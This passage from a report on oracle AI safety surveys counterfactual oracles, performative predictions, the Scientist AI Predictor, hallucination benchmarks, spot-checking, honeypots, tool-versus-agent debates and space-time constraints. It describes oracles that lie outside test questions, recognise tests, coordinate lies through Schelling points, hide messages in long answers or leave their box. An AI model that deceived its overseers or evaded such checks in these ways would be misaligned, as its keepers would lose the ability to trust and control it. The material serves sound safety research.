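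The chance of an erasure, *P(E)*, multiplies every answer's score equally, so it doesn't affect which answer is best. The best answer is 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the oracle's answer. An unread answer can't influence *F*, so the oracle can't make a forecast come true by choosing it.

The oracle acts as if its answer will vanish, just as it would under utility indifference, but the designers don't have to edit its goals. They do have to assume that it maximises the reward they defined and that it can't tamper with the automatic judge. The keepers also have to ask questions that the judge can mark without their help. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after an erasure, or the oracle has no reason to answer well.

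When an answer is erased, the keepers also have to go without one. If they put the same question to a second oracle, the first may foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's reply, so its forecast would again include people's reactions to a forecast. On the other hand, the design doesn't limit the length of an answer, as the low-bandwidth oracle does, and the keepers can ask many questions at once and add up the scores.

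### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the companies' profits were the whole numbers from 0 to 25. When a forecast was public, it influenced investors and customers, and the company made 70% of the profit it would have made if nobody had seen the forecast, plus 60% of the predicted profit.

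The network learned only from erasures. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, while its error in the public episodes did not. Take the company whose unread profit is 6. If the oracle announces a prediction *p*, the profit becomes

$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6p = 4.2 + 0.6p$$

The counterfactual oracle announces 6, and the company makes 7.8. If the oracle announced 7.8 instead, the company would make 8.88. Only an announcement of 10.5 would come true, because 10.5 is the solution to *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*. Even a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle would therefore make public forecasts that are always too low, by 30% of the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast.

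This shows what kind of answer the design produces, but it doesn't test safety, since a network this small couldn't have manipulated anyone under any reward. It also suggests that the oracle may learn slowly. If erasures happened once in a thousand questions, it would need a million questions to learn from a thousand results.

How much the inaccuracy matters depends on how strongly people react. The keepers could correct the forecast if they knew the reaction formula, because 10.5 is 1.75 times 6, but they will rarely know it for a question that matters. A commenter on *The germ of an idea* worried that an oracle's predictions about a world where nobody can read them become less relevant the more the oracle benefits humanity.

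*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that learns a world model designed to differ from reality, works out the best action in that model, and then takes the same action in the real world. Holtman uses this method for emergency stop buttons as well as for a counterfactual oracle. The oracle plans for a world where its answer has no effect, so the answer will still be wrong about a world that it does affect.

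### Predictions that change what they predict

A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the thing predicted. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the problem back to a debate that began in the 1920s about whether anyone can predict social events at all, given that people hear the predictions. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can exist. For a probability, the condition is

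$$P(B \mid A,\ \text{answer} = p) = p$$

where *B* is the event in question and *A* is what the questioner already knows. The left side is the probability of *B* once the oracle has announced *p*. If it changes smoothly with *p*, at least one answer must satisfy the equation. A graph of the outcome against the forecast starts at or above the diagonal on the left and ends at or below it on the right, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

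A question can have more than one self-consistent forecast. The company's profit has only one, because each extra point of forecast adds just 0.6 points of profit. Several become possible when, over some range, a rise in the forecast produces a larger rise in the outcome. The bank run described earlier is the extreme case.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely a start-up is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everybody works. With Heitzig's numbers, announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes it the actual probability of success, but 0.8 is unstable. A forecast slightly below 0.8 leads to a lower probability than it states, and repeated corrections bring it down to 0.1, while a forecast slightly above 0.8 rises to 0.9.

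Accuracy can't determine which number to announce. Suppose the oracle is scored on the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A correct forecast of *p* has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for 0.8 and 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The oracle therefore has a reason to avoid 0.8, which leaves the future less predictable. The score gives it no reason to choose between 0.1 and 0.9, even though announcing 0.1 would almost certainly ruin the company and announcing 0.9 would almost certainly save it. The founder's future will depend on whatever else influences the oracle's choice, and Heitzig suggests that hidden goals could develop through choices like this.

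### Answering with a set

A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast. Heitzig objects that this assumption is false by the time the questioner uses the answer, and that anyone who asks a question already expects to read the reply. The founder would learn what the company's odds would be if neither the founder nor the investors saw the forecast. People consult oracles to act on what they learn, so Heitzig wants the answers to keep influencing events without letting the oracle choose how.

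Under the proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities. The probability of success is *f(C)* after the oracle announces the set *C*, and *f*(∅) if it declines to answer. Requiring only that *f(C)* lie somewhere in *C* would still leave the oracle with a choice. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} can both pass, and neither contains the other, so the oracle would have to pick one. The useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" would always pass.

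Heitzig therefore imposes a stronger condition:

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

A reader may take any part *C′* of the reported set *C* and act as if it were the whole answer. The condition requires that the resulting probability still be in *C*, and that every number in *C* result from some such reading. Making *C* larger can only add possible readings, and for operations of this type the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution, called the least fixed point, which lies inside every other solution. The oracle reports that solution, so it has no choice about which one to give.

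The oracle can build its answer by starting with an empty set. In the start-up example, Heitzig assumes that the company has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, so the oracle adds 0.4 to the set. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, so it adds 0.31 too. A reader could then act on 0.31 alone, which leads to about 0.23, or on both numbers, which leads to about 0.27. The set keeps growing until it contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It never includes 0.8 or 0.9, because it starts below 0.8 and the corrections lead downwards from there.

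Heitzig also offers a more even-handed rule that starts with all the self-consistent forecasts already in the set. For the start-up, it gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. A simpler version reports only unbroken ranges. It applies if higher forecasts never reduce the chance of success, and if announcing a range never produces a result outside those produced by announcing its individual values. The answer then runs from the probability without a forecast to the probability that repeated corrections would reach. For the start-up, that would be 0.1 to 0.4.

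These rules remove the oracle's discretion, but they can serve the person asking poorly. If the simpler version's conditions held, a founder who heard "0.1 to 0.4" would end up with a chance of at most about 0.31, although an announcement of 0.9 would also have come true. Under the even-handed rule, the answer includes the better future, but "between 10% and 90%" is little help to anyone deciding whether to invest. Somebody has to choose between the rules, and in this example the choice has a large effect on what happens. The advantage is that people make that choice in advance, without knowing which companies it will help.

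The method also depends on good estimates of *f* for answers the oracle never gives, but only the announced answer can be tested against what happens. Heitzig lists this problem among the open questions.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The counterfactual oracle is a reward-seeking agent whose designers arrange the reward so that manipulation doesn't increase it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) hope instead to train a system that never develops preferences about the world. This system, the Predictor (*Q*), estimates the probability that a statement is true. It is the central part of the Scientist AI, which the Montréal nonprofit LawZero is developing. Training pushes the Predictor's estimates towards the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from broad assumptions and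 updating on a fixed set of data.

Most of that data is text that people wrote for their own purposes, so a system that learns to continue it may also learn to imitate human aims, including self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label the data before training. They would treat direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and turn almost everything else into a record of which source made the claim and when. The false statement "The Earth is flat" would become the true statement "this society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat".

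The Predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did. A second component, the Explainer, suggests explanations, which must always include the possibility that the claim is true. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine somebody flooding the internet with flat-Earth pages. An ordinary language model would become more likely to say that the Earth is flat, whereas the Predictor should mainly learn more about the people who say so.

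The other main requirement is consequence-invariant training. Training must not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If its developers later observe what an answer led to, they may add that to a future Predictor's data like any other record.

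Bengio and colleagues also express this idea mathematically, using rearrangements of the future that leave the past and the initial probabilities unchanged. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts affect the odds. Reflecting any future about 0 gives another that was equally likely at the start, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat the two alike. It can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would then also have to steer it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The property therefore rules out many hidden targets but not all of them, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

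For performative questions, the Predictor doesn't choose what to announce. A separate program, the scaffold, asks it what would happen if the system gave a particular answer *q*, and looks for a value that satisfies

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the background information, and "do" means that the scaffold sets the released answer, *Q̃*, to *q*. For the company in the experiment, the scaffold would find that announcing 6 leads to 7.8 and announcing 10.5 leads to 10.5. If several values work, it chooses among them using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers the least fixed point as a rule for this step, although that rule produces a set and the scaffold releases a single answer.

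The scaffold's guardrail also uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm would be if the system released an answer than if it withheld it. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the system gives no answer. This partly addresses the worry that an indifferent oracle would never warn anyone, because the designers build concern for consequences into the guardrail, which acts on the Predictor's estimates.

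### What the safety bound assumes

Training a neural network involves chance, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount. Their main theorem states that

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

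The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous after *t* steps of training. If all the randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into bands by their distance from the ideal answers, *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band. *C*_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion in each band were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

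The theorem follows from these definitions in a few lines, so the case for safety depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R*_shell is small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

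The paper calls this figure an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had not learned how flattery can harm a vulnerable person might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had this blind spot, the share would be at least 10⁻³. Nobody can calculate *R*_shell or *C*_bad in practice. The paper acknowledges that experiments could show a claimed value to be too low but could not prove it correct on their own.

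They expect *C*_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly push towards dangerous Predictors. Dangerous Predictors could still become more common if they shared some feature that training favours, and the theorem requires a limit on this effect. The bound also measures danger by the beliefs of an ideal reasoner with the same data. If the data contain too little about some hazard, that reasoner will miss it too, and the Predictor will count as safe.

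LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the work, describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". It adds that the argument covers only the risk of the Predictor developing hidden goals, not misuse of an honest Predictor, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude interacting Predictors. They state what data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

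### Objections and replies

One objection that Bengio and colleagues discuss is that any sufficiently capable system trained to reduce its prediction errors might learn to make the world easier to predict. They reply that the Predictor trains on a fixed collection of data, so changing the world can't improve its score. This is convincing as long as the developers follow the rule, which also applies to their own choices. If a company compared two finished Predictors and kept the one whose forecasts had worked out better for its customers, it would be selecting for consequences, even if the training code didn't.

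Training might also produce a Predictor with a goal-seeking process inside it, even though nobody rewarded one. Yudkowsky's argument gives this worry some support, since excellent predictions need a powerful search, which might develop aims of its own. The authors answer that such a process would still have to produce a rare, coordinated pattern of errors to get harmful answers past the guardrail. This answer is no stronger than the argument that *R*_shell is small.

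The Predictor might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI has to express its explanations as ordinary statements, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each one, so a plausible story that doesn't support its conclusion should reduce its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because a network may hold beliefs it never states, but they argue that the safety bound doesn't need a complete one.

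Other critics doubt that the Predictor will understand a factual question in fields where nearly all its data consist of claims. In politics, for example, it would see many statements about what a minister intended but no direct measurement of the intention. The reply is that the Predictor is expected to carry over what it learns from science and mathematics, and to treat the truth of each claim as something to infer. This is a premise for experiments to test. If the premise is false, the Predictor might report what people would say while appearing to report what is true.

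The line between predicting and acting may be the hardest to defend. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but they don't count a classifier that simply learns from observations. But a developer could train a classifier to estimate how likely each chess move is to lead to a win, then always play the move with the highest estimate. The resulting system would play to win, although its only learned part makes predictions. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its Predictor isn't. They want any such agency to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it, and they leave the safety of those larger systems to future work.

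## Using an oracle: questions, checks and the pull towards agents

So far, this report has covered ways to stop an oracle from doing harm. Its operators also want true, usable answers, and they need a way to check whether they are getting them.

### What counts as an accurate answer

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2012) calls accuracy a strictly simpler problem than making a general AI safe, but accuracy is still hard to define. The paper points out that an exhaustive list of atoms can be a true but useless answer. A useful answer leaves out nearly everything, so the oracle has to judge what the person asking would want to know, and it can mislead them without saying anything false. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, repeats Armstrong's warning that a summary might omit a plan's main drawback or describe the plan in the most attractive way.

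The keepers could set a stricter standard and punish the oracle for any statement that might be false. Hardly anything about the future is certain, so the oracle would do best by answering "undetermined" nearly every time. Asking for probabilities avoids this, because a proper scoring rule, like the one for the counterfactual oracle, rewards the oracle for stating exactly as much confidence as it has. But a scoring rule requires a result, such as a company's profit, to compare with the answer. For "Will this reform make people better off?", there is no such result until somebody defines "better off". People with different values, such as libertarians and communists, will define it differently, so they can't use accuracy as a shared standard for questions like that.

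### How often current models guess

Language models already have to choose between answering and admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing firm, asks them factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and takes no points away for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model failed to get right:

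$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model that admitted ignorance whenever it didn't know would score 0%, and one that always guessed would score close to 100%.

In late 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, came third at 8%, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to decline questions it can't answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%, and had the best net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%, which means that when it didn't have the right answer, it guessed more often than not.

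These figures have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, and the current version of the benchmark is harder. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's best model also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies of the launch page to show that the company first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% the same afternoon. These figures could both be consistent with 51%, because a hallucination rate depends on which questions are asked and what the errors are divided by. Suppose a model answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on four and declines one. It is wrong on 4% of the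 questions, but its hallucination rate by the definition above is 80%. The higher figure matters more for an oracle, because people would mainly ask it about things at the edge of human knowledge.

A benchmark like this can only use questions whose answers people already know. It also measures ordinary mistakes, but an oracle with something to gain might answer every benchmark question correctly and lie elsewhere.

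### Choosing the questions

The keepers can reduce the damage from a false answer by choosing their questions carefully. The 2012 paper recommends asking for predictions before plans and narrow questions before open ones. It also recommends seeking answers that people can check, that lead to actions they can reverse, and that don't disrupt society.

Its examples are a bulldozer and the world economy. If the oracle designs a better bulldozer, engineers can study the drawings, build one, test it in an empty field and scrap it if it performs badly. Nobody can try out a plan for reorganising the world economy without applying it to the real one. The effects would take years to appear and would be hard to separate from those of other events. By the time people decided the plan was bad, the institutions it replaced might no longer exist.

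A bulldozer designed by an oracle could still contain a hidden flaw, and testing it in a field would reveal only the flaws that appear under those conditions, so a simple design is better than a brilliant one that nobody understands. The preference for predictions has exceptions. A plan for a better door hinge is safer than a public forecast that a bank will fail, because the forecast can cause the failure. Predictions are safest when people's reactions can't affect the outcome, as with the path of a comet.

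Narrow questions help because they give the oracle less influence over what its operators think about next. An operator who asks "How strong is this alloy at 600 degrees?" has already chosen the subject, whereas "What should we know about alloys?" leaves more of that choice to the oracle.

This advice excludes much of what people would want from a superintelligence, but not all of it, because some problems are very hard to solve and easy to check. Finding the factors of a huge number may be beyond any human, for instance, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors together to check them.

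### Checking answers at random

For answers that take more work to check, Armstrong proposes testing a random sample. The keepers ask only questions they could solve themselves, given enough time, and then check perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively.

Suppose a share *p* of all the oracle's answers are false. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.003 and *n* = 1,000, this is

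$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05$$

An oracle that gave false answers at least 0.3% of the time would therefore pass the test at most about one time in twenty. If it passes, the keepers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. The total number of answers makes almost no difference, so a thousand checks are enough for ten thousand answers or ten million.

The keepers have to wait until the oracle has answered and then choose which answers to check, using a random draw that it can't predict. If they rely on test questions instead, an oracle that recognises them can answer those honestly and lie in the rest, and its perfect score will be no evidence about the answers that people use. The same problem arises if they check only the answers that are easy to check, since the oracle may know which ones those are. It also makes sense to withhold the answers until the checks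 are done, because a lie could cause harm before anyone discovers it.

Even if the check finds no errors, it only puts an upper bound on how often the oracle lies. Among a million answers, an error rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 false ones. If the oracle needs to tell only one lie, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample will miss it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is false, the keepers would have to check about three million answers and find no errors.

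The risk of being caught also doesn't deter an oracle with a lot to gain. In the earlier invented example, an honest answer is worth 10 to the oracle and being released is worth 1,000, so the keepers would have to check more than 99% of the answers to make honesty the better choice. They can do better by checking every high-stakes answer and a sample of the rest, provided they can tell which answers are high-stakes. Sampling suits large numbers of small questions, where no single mistake would be a disaster.

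### Honeypots and second opinions

A honeypot, the tempting forbidden resource described earlier, tests the oracle's conduct instead of its answers. Armstrong compares it to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which could work as a test only while Adam and Eve were less clever than whoever set it. Some models released in 2026 already show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in such tests is becoming weaker evidence.

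The keepers could also put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. An oracle that lies will give a different answer from the others unless they all tell the same lie. There are usually many false answers and only one true one, which makes the truth a Schelling point (named after the economist Thomas Schelling), a choice that separate parties can converge on without communicating because it stands out. Armstrong expects the method to work best if the oracles are very different and don't know one another's goals, so this is a rare case where restricting what an oracle learns is useful.

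However, the truth may not be the only answer that stands out. If every oracle would benefit from release, they may all settle on the same lie without communicating, as the two oracles with 5 bits each could. Copies of a single model are especially poor checks on one another, because they can predict one another's answers. Even honest oracles may make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data.

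Lying oracles can agree even more easily when answers are short. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will match. The keepers can make lies harder to coordinate by asking for a longer answer, such as an eight-digit number, but every extra digit gives the oracles more room for a hidden message.

### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

All these checks assume that the oracle may want to deceive its keepers. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned that assumption in a critical review of the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that the 2012 paper took for granted that an oracle is an "agent trapped in a box". Most software isn't an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ignore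 it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

Karnofsky described agents and tools as programs that begin with the same step, calculating which action would maximise some quantity *P* given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports the calculation in a form that people can follow, including the likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. If more data would help, the tool recommends collecting it. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action in modern software, so Karnofsky thought they could leave the action out. The Scientist AI is a more recent attempt at such a system.

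Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that both steps hide hard problems. The calculation can't cover every possible action, so the program has to search, and what it finds depends on how it searches as well as on *P*. For example, mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to show that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in twenty moves or fewer, and they did it by inventing new algorithms. A tool that planned better than all of humanity would also need to do original research and write its own code, making it very different from a route finder.

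The program's report to its users causes more trouble. If asked to explain a chess move, IBM's Deep Blue could have offered only a tree of billions of possible move sequences. A planning program might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers will then want the program to choose plans and explanations that people understand, which requires it to predict how people will react to them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader of Karnofsky's article. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient believes it and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

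This result requires a program that chooses its reports by their effects. Karnofsky's tool chooses only the action by its effects and displays it in a fixed format, so the example doesn't apply to the simplest tools. But a fixed format works for a road map because drivers already understand roads. The further a plan goes beyond what its readers can understand, the more somebody has to decide what to tell them, and the stronger Yudkowsky's objection becomes. He left open whether this sort of planning program might still be the best design.

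*Tools want to become agents* raises another problem, one that doesn't depend on deception. Suppose people ask a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else they own. The best plan could well be to let the AI act, in which case an honest tool would recommend that.

### Why people build agents

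Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because most software can. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without a user's approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mixture. In the discussion of Karnofsky's article, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described usually writing a program to answer a question and then, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned from long experience how to keep such programs from making a mess, but they still produced surprises.

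Competition strengthens the temptation. The 2012 paper recognised that it could undermine precautions, since a team that checks its oracle's answers may lose to one that doesn't. Karnofsky addressed the worry that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to use a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy is security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents. That is a reasonable reply to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to develop such a theory, but it implies that tools won't replace agents unless somebody enforces the choice.

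Gwern explains the economic pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule about the limits of speeding up part of a process. If human review takes a share *h* of the total time, then however fast the rest becomes, the whole process can speed up by at most a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to review it. Skipping the review saves a tenth of the time. If a later AI needs only six minutes, skipping the review cuts the total from 66 minutes to six, making the work eleven times faster. As the AI gets faster, supervision slows the work by a larger factor. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each order.

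The reviewer may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players left most moves to several programs and picked among their suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its recommendations before following them. Drivers who follow Google Maps can change traffic across a city, although the program doesn't steer their cars.

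Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more efficiently. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so with enough experience the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. A particular agent may not learn to perform that well, though. Language models get much of their ability from tool-like training, in which they learn to predict a fixed collection of text. The economic argument doesn't depend on agents being more intelligent, because a company may prefer a slightly less intelligent system that finishes the job to a better one that only gives advice. Gwern allows that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the move towards agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

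By 2026 the market had largely moved towards agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that laboratories are making their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Many of Artificial Analysis's tests now measure finished work, such as spreadsheets, presentations, software repairs and changes to a company's records. In one test, agents complete tasks across simulated business applications and are scored on the objectives they meet without breaking the rules. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on this test, compared with 67% and 62% for two competitors' models and 60% for its predecessor.

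These agents also support Karnofsky's claim that the steps are separable. A language model produces text, and an ordinary program around it either shows the text to a person or executes it as commands. Cautious users can leave out the execution step, but anyone with access to the model can put it back. An AI therefore stays limited to answering questions only if every user keeps choosing to use it that way, which usually means giving something up. Once a system is sending commands to other computers, limiting the length of its answers does little to contain it, and limiting where those commands can take effect matters more.

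## Why limits on space, time and identity come before moral rules

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought an oracle's designers should get non-moral constraints right before trying to teach it ethics. "Keep your deliberate effects inside this room", a deadline and a ban on making copies can all be stated without mentioning harm, fairness or rights. People with opposed values could accept the same constraints, which should also be far shorter to state than any system of ethics. And moral rules can go badly wrong in a machine that misunderstands space, time or its own identity.

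### What opposed groups would all ask for

Groups with opposed values could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* includes even neo-Nazis among these groups, and Armstrong adds that "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant for safe OAI" (oracle AI).

Starting with limits on space, time and identity would let rivals share research on confinement without first agreeing on what is good. Even people with a lot in common often disagree about morality. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, and Gabriel Alfour both worry about the risks of AI. In *Dialogue* (2026), they compared their views on several moral questions, including abortion, which davidad thought had almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once the fetus could survive outside the womb.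 Alfour replied that many people do see moral weight in the early weeks, and that survival is a strange place to draw the line, since most babies couldn't survive without their parents either. They could still agree on whether a computer was in its room without resolving this disagreement.

This agreement doesn't extend to how owners use their oracles, or to the right answers to questions that depend on values.

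### Counting the bits

The companion paper uses this argument to roughly compare difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length. A free AI's specification has to include everything the groups disagree about, which an oracle's can leave out. Armstrong concludes that a safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder" than a safe oracle.

The paper doesn't explain how a difference in length becomes orders of magnitude, but one way is to imagine somebody writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of *K* bits is 2⁻ᴷ, so the oracle's specification is easier to hit by a factor of

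$$2^{\,K_{\text{values}} - K_{\text{oracle}}}$$

If specifying the values takes 100 more bits, about as much as twelve typed characters, the factor is about 10³⁰. Nobody designs an AI at random, and Armstrong asks readers not to take the argument too literally. The simpler point that a short specification leaves less to get wrong doesn't depend on these numbers.

The length also depends on the language. "Stay in the box" is short in English because English speakers already know what staying is. A machine without that concept would need a much longer instruction. But a moral code has to pay the same cost if it relies on the same concepts. Let *M* be a set of moral rules whose full statement includes a definition of space and time, *S*. Then, roughly,

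$$K(M) \approx K(S) + K(M \mid S)$$

where *K(M | S)* is the extra length needed once *S* is available. However long *S* turns out to be, *M* can't be much shorter.

A newer objection is that designers may not have to write the values down. In the 2026 conversation *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, Vals and davidad discussed how much information an AI needs to start with values that will improve as it reflects on them, and davidad suggested "gigabits". That supports Armstrong's view that values take a long description. But the text that language models learn from may already contain that information. A model reads this text before anyone trains it to pursue goals, so its designers would only have to point to the part they want. The length that matters is then *K(M | T)*, where *T* is the training text, and this could be small even if *K(M)* is billions of bits.

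For an AI that learned from rewards alone, without human text, davidad still thinks the right rewards would be almost impossibly hard to specify. AlphaZero is an example of such an AI. It taught itself board games and became a powerful optimiser with no morality.

This weakens the description-length argument as applied to language models, although the same text teaches them what rooms and hours are, so non-moral constraints also become shorter to describe. Those constraints keep one clear advantage because people can check them more easily. Instruments can detect a radio signal leaving a building, but not whether a system's idea of goodness matches its designers'.

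### A microsecond to live

According to the companion paper, the hardest part of controlling an oracle with explicit rules is defining space and time. Once the oracle understands both correctly, its designers can add many other limits fairly easily, such as a deadline for each answer or a list of the resources it may use.

Armstrong's example is a rule that killing someone painlessly for the sake of some other good is no crime if that person is going to die within a microsecond anyway. With an ordinary clock, the rule permits almost nothing. But an agent that can redefine its units of time could define a second as a thousand years. The table shows the consequences, assuming that about 60 million people die each year.

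| What the agent calls one second | Real length of its "microsecond" | People the rule lets it kill |
|---|---|---|
| One second | A millionth of a second | Practically nobody |
| A thousand years | About 9 hours | About 60,000 at any moment |
| A hundred million years | A century | Almost everyone alive |

The moral rule is worded the same way in every row. A reviewer who read only that rule would find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in the definition of a second. Limits on how long the agent may cause pain would fail in the same way. So would the steep discount rate meant to stop an oracle from making long plans. If the oracle values a result half as much for each hour of delay, but an "hour" lasts a century, it can still plan very far ahead.

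Identity matters just as much, because "Never kill a person" offers little protection if the agent doesn't count its copies' actions as its own. To follow a rule about consequences, the agent also has to know where it is and which events it causes. Armstrong therefore wanted the oracle to understand its own existence, location and place in the chain of causes before it received rules that depend on them.

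The dependence argument is most convincing for a machine that treats explicit rules as definitions. People learn that killing is wrong without a rigorous theory of time, and someone with a broken clock would still refuse to kill, because they would notice from their many other beliefs that something was wrong. A system that learned its concepts from human text might have similar overlapping safeguards, but they would need testing before anyone could rely on them. A correct clock prevents one kind of moral error, but it doesn't give the agent any morality.

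### When a rule to protect life backfires

The 2012 paper describes a case in which a moral rule itself causes the trouble. An oracle instructed to protect human life simulates people while working on its answers. It applies the rule to the simulated people too, and expands to keep them running.

Suppose the keepers ask how the public would react to a new tax, and the oracle finds that the most accurate method is to simulate a thousand people in detail. If the simulation is good enough, these people may have thoughts and feelings, which would give the oracle good reason to treat their lives as morally important. Stopping the program would then mean killing them. At a hundred such questions a day, the oracle would have more than 36 million people to look after within a year, using the limited hardware in its box.

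Here the oracle hasn't redefined anything. It may even understand the rule better than the people who wrote it. To prevent the expansion, the designers would have to put the spatial limit above the moral rule. If they only subtracted a penalty *c* for leaving the box and added a value *v* for each life saved, the oracle would leave as soon as the number of lives at stake exceeded

$$\frac{c}{v}$$

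An oracle can make the number of lives at stake as large as it likes by simulating more people. If the limit on where it can act takes absolute priority over moral rules, the oracle would stay in its box however many lives it thought it could save outside. The designers would have to accept this even if those lives were real.

### Whether the hard problem comes back

One passage of the companion paper seems to contradict the claim that a safe oracle is far easier to specify. In it, Armstrong concedes that designing a friendly utility function, one that would reliably keep an AI from harming humanity, is "not much simpler" for an oracle.

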